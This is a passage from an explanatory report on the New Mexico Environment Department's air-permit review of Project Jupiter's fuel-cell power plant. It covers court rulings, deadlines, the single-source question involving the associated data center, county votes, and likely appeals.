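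On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the halt and denied the group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports that opponents lost two challenges that day. The other challenge was probably the Center for Biological Diversity's case about construction water, since the project regained access to that water at about the same time.

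The ruling did not approve the plant. The developers' argument about later appeals probably influenced it, because courts rarely intervene before an agency has decided a case. By the time of the ruling, Shepherd had gone and the September 14 hearing date had passed, so the worst features of the schedule no longer applied. Although the opponents lost, they got much of the time they had asked for.

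### October and November

The process restarted with 67 days left before the deadline. Within two days in mid-October, Searchlight New Mexico reported the doubled pollution estimates, Oracle proposed its revised design, and Gentin reported another delay. By October 30, neither NMED nor a hearing officer would rule whether the timetable was still realistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

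In early November, NMED and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing. It was the developers' first request for a delay, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing* (Gentin, 2026). Two months earlier, the developers had told the Supreme Court that there was "no time to waste."

The October revision is the most likely reason for the change. NMED wrote the July draft permit for a plant with higher emissions, and its May letter allows an extension if an application changes substantially during review. A hearing on an outdated draft would also have given opponents easy grounds for appeal. Waiting for new modeling and a new draft could save the developers time in the end.

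The joint request was undecided as of the latest reports, from November 5, and the November 23 deadline has since passed. NMED almost certainly missed it, because the 45 days for written arguments and objections would not have fit before that date. Missing the deadline does not automatically give YGI a permit. State law requires NMED to tell YGI in writing why it needs more time.

A new hearing would need at least 30 days' public notice. If the hearing officer also kept the 45 days in Shepherd's first order, a decision could not have come before January 19, 2027, even if NMED had published the notice on November 5. The hearing, transcript and report would add more time. Governor Lujan Grisham leaves office at the end of 2026, so an appointee of the next governor may make the decision.

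### Whether the plant and the data center are one source

The main legal question is whether NMED should judge the power plant alone or together with the data center it serves. The dispute over the two turbine plants involved the same three-part test (industrial grouping, common control, and contiguous or adjacent land) and the same 250-ton threshold for stricter federal review.

NMED's preliminary view is that the plant is a separate source. The department wrote "N/A" beside all three parts of the test. It explained that different companies own and operate the plant and the data center, and that the data center emits nothing. It promised to revisit the question if the data center or another associated company applied for an air permit.

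YGI told the department that information about the data center was not relevant to its application. The company added that it expected the data center would "not operate any pollutant-emitting activities subject to permitting." This is narrower than a promise of no emissions because it would allow equipment too small to need a permit, such as a diesel fire pump. It is also an expectation, which the companies could later revise.

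Critics answer that the plant exists only because of the campus, and Elaine Cimino's objection to piecemeal review applies here too. The critics have a good case on two parts of the test. Regulators often put a facility in the same industrial grouping as the one it mainly supports, and NMED describes the data center as "nearby (potentially adjacent)."

Common control is harder to establish. BorderPlex is YGI's parent company, and a draft of the county's benefits agreement lists YGI with the companies that lease the data centers. But since 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. Bloom would run the fuel cells and Oracle the computers, so it is possible that neither would have that power over the other. Doña Ana County's title to the property under the bond arrangement would probably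 not count as control, because the county would not run either facility.

Combining the two would change nothing at present, because a data center with no emissions adds nothing to the plant's total. The answer would matter if the companies later installed diesel generators. For emergency generators, regulators usually assume 500 hours of use a year. A 3 MW diesel generator that emits 6 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, a typical rate without extra controls, would add:

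3,000 kW × 500 hours × 6 grams = 9 million grams, or about 9.9 tons a year

The plant's NOx limit of 37.2 tons is 212.8 tons below the threshold. Adding 22 such generators would use up that margin, and they could supply only about 4% of a 1,600 MW campus. If a second fuel-cell plant had the same emission rates and was at least 55% as large as the first, the two together would also exceed the 250-ton threshold, in their case for carbon monoxide.

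NMED has tried to prevent YGI from getting a simple permit now and adding dirtier equipment later. In its analysis, NMED warns that if YGI asks to add turbines or engines, the plant may have to go through federal review "as if construction has not yet commenced." That warning covers changes to YGI's own permit, but if another company installed generators at the data center, the single-source question would arise again.

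The answer could also affect the buildings already standing. If they were part of the same source as the fuel cells, opponents could argue that the builders had started construction without a permit. The developers would have a good defense, because the rule is not meant to control buildings that emit nothing. In 2025 the EPA also said that companies could build the non-emitting parts of a site before getting a federal construction permit.

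### What the county voted on

Doña Ana County does not decide on the air permit. The Community Monitoring Committee that its commissioners considered in September 2026 could track whether the companies keep their promises, but it could not approve the power plant, stop it or change its emission limits.

The commissioners' October 27 breach vote is more relevant to the plant, because it challenged Oracle's plan for a grid connection. If the commissioners block the connection, the campus will depend entirely on the fuel cells and therefore on the permit. If they accept Oracle's December offer, the company will have another source of power while it waits, though probably not enough for the whole campus.

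Residents are still challenging the September 2025 bond vote in court. One of the plaintiffs, Jose Saldaña Jr., is also one of the residents in the permit case. In early September 2026, the developers tried to add 15 documents to the record, saying that commissioners had access to more information before the vote than they had claimed. Judge Jennifer DeLaney accepted six and rejected nine, according to Searchlight New Mexico. Maslyn Locke, the residents' lawyer, said the developers wanted to justify the county's decision after the fact. If the residents win, the project could lose its tax arrangement, which covers both the power plant and the data centers, but NMED could still issue the air permit.

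### Possible outcomes and appeals

| Outcome | Who would probably appeal | What could happen at the site |
|---|---|---|
| NMED issues the permit YGI wants | Opponents | Work on the fuel cells could begin unless a board or court stopped it |
| NMED issues it with tighter conditions | Either side or both | Work could begin under those conditions |
| NMED refuses | YGI | No fuel cells unless YGI won its appeal or a new permit |
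| YGI withdraws and applies again | Nobody | A new review of about four months, or longer with a hearing |

The second outcome looks most likely. NMED has said twice that it intends to issue the permit or could do so, and the developers have already offered lower limits. A refusal would become much more likely if the new modeling showed a violation of an air standard. The July analysis found none, but annual PM2.5 is only slightly below the current federal limit.

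Anyone who took part in the case and is harmed by the decision has 30 days to ask the state's Environmental Improvement Board for a hearing. The board can uphold, change or reverse the decision of the New Mexico Environment Department (NMED). NMED's list of pending cases includes two such petitions over refused air permits, so a petition from YGI would not be unusual. The losing side could then go to the state Court of Appeals, which would consider whether the decision was arbitrary, lacked substantial evidence or broke the law. Opponents could raise the rushed schedule, the refusal of discovery and the single-source question there.

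An appeal would not automatically stop construction. Opponents would have to ask for a stay, and the developers would have to decide whether to wait or to install billions of dollars of equipment under a permit they might lose. Opponents could also challenge the plant's federal operating permit. The EPA can object to a state's draft of that permit, and if it does not, members of the public can petition it to object.
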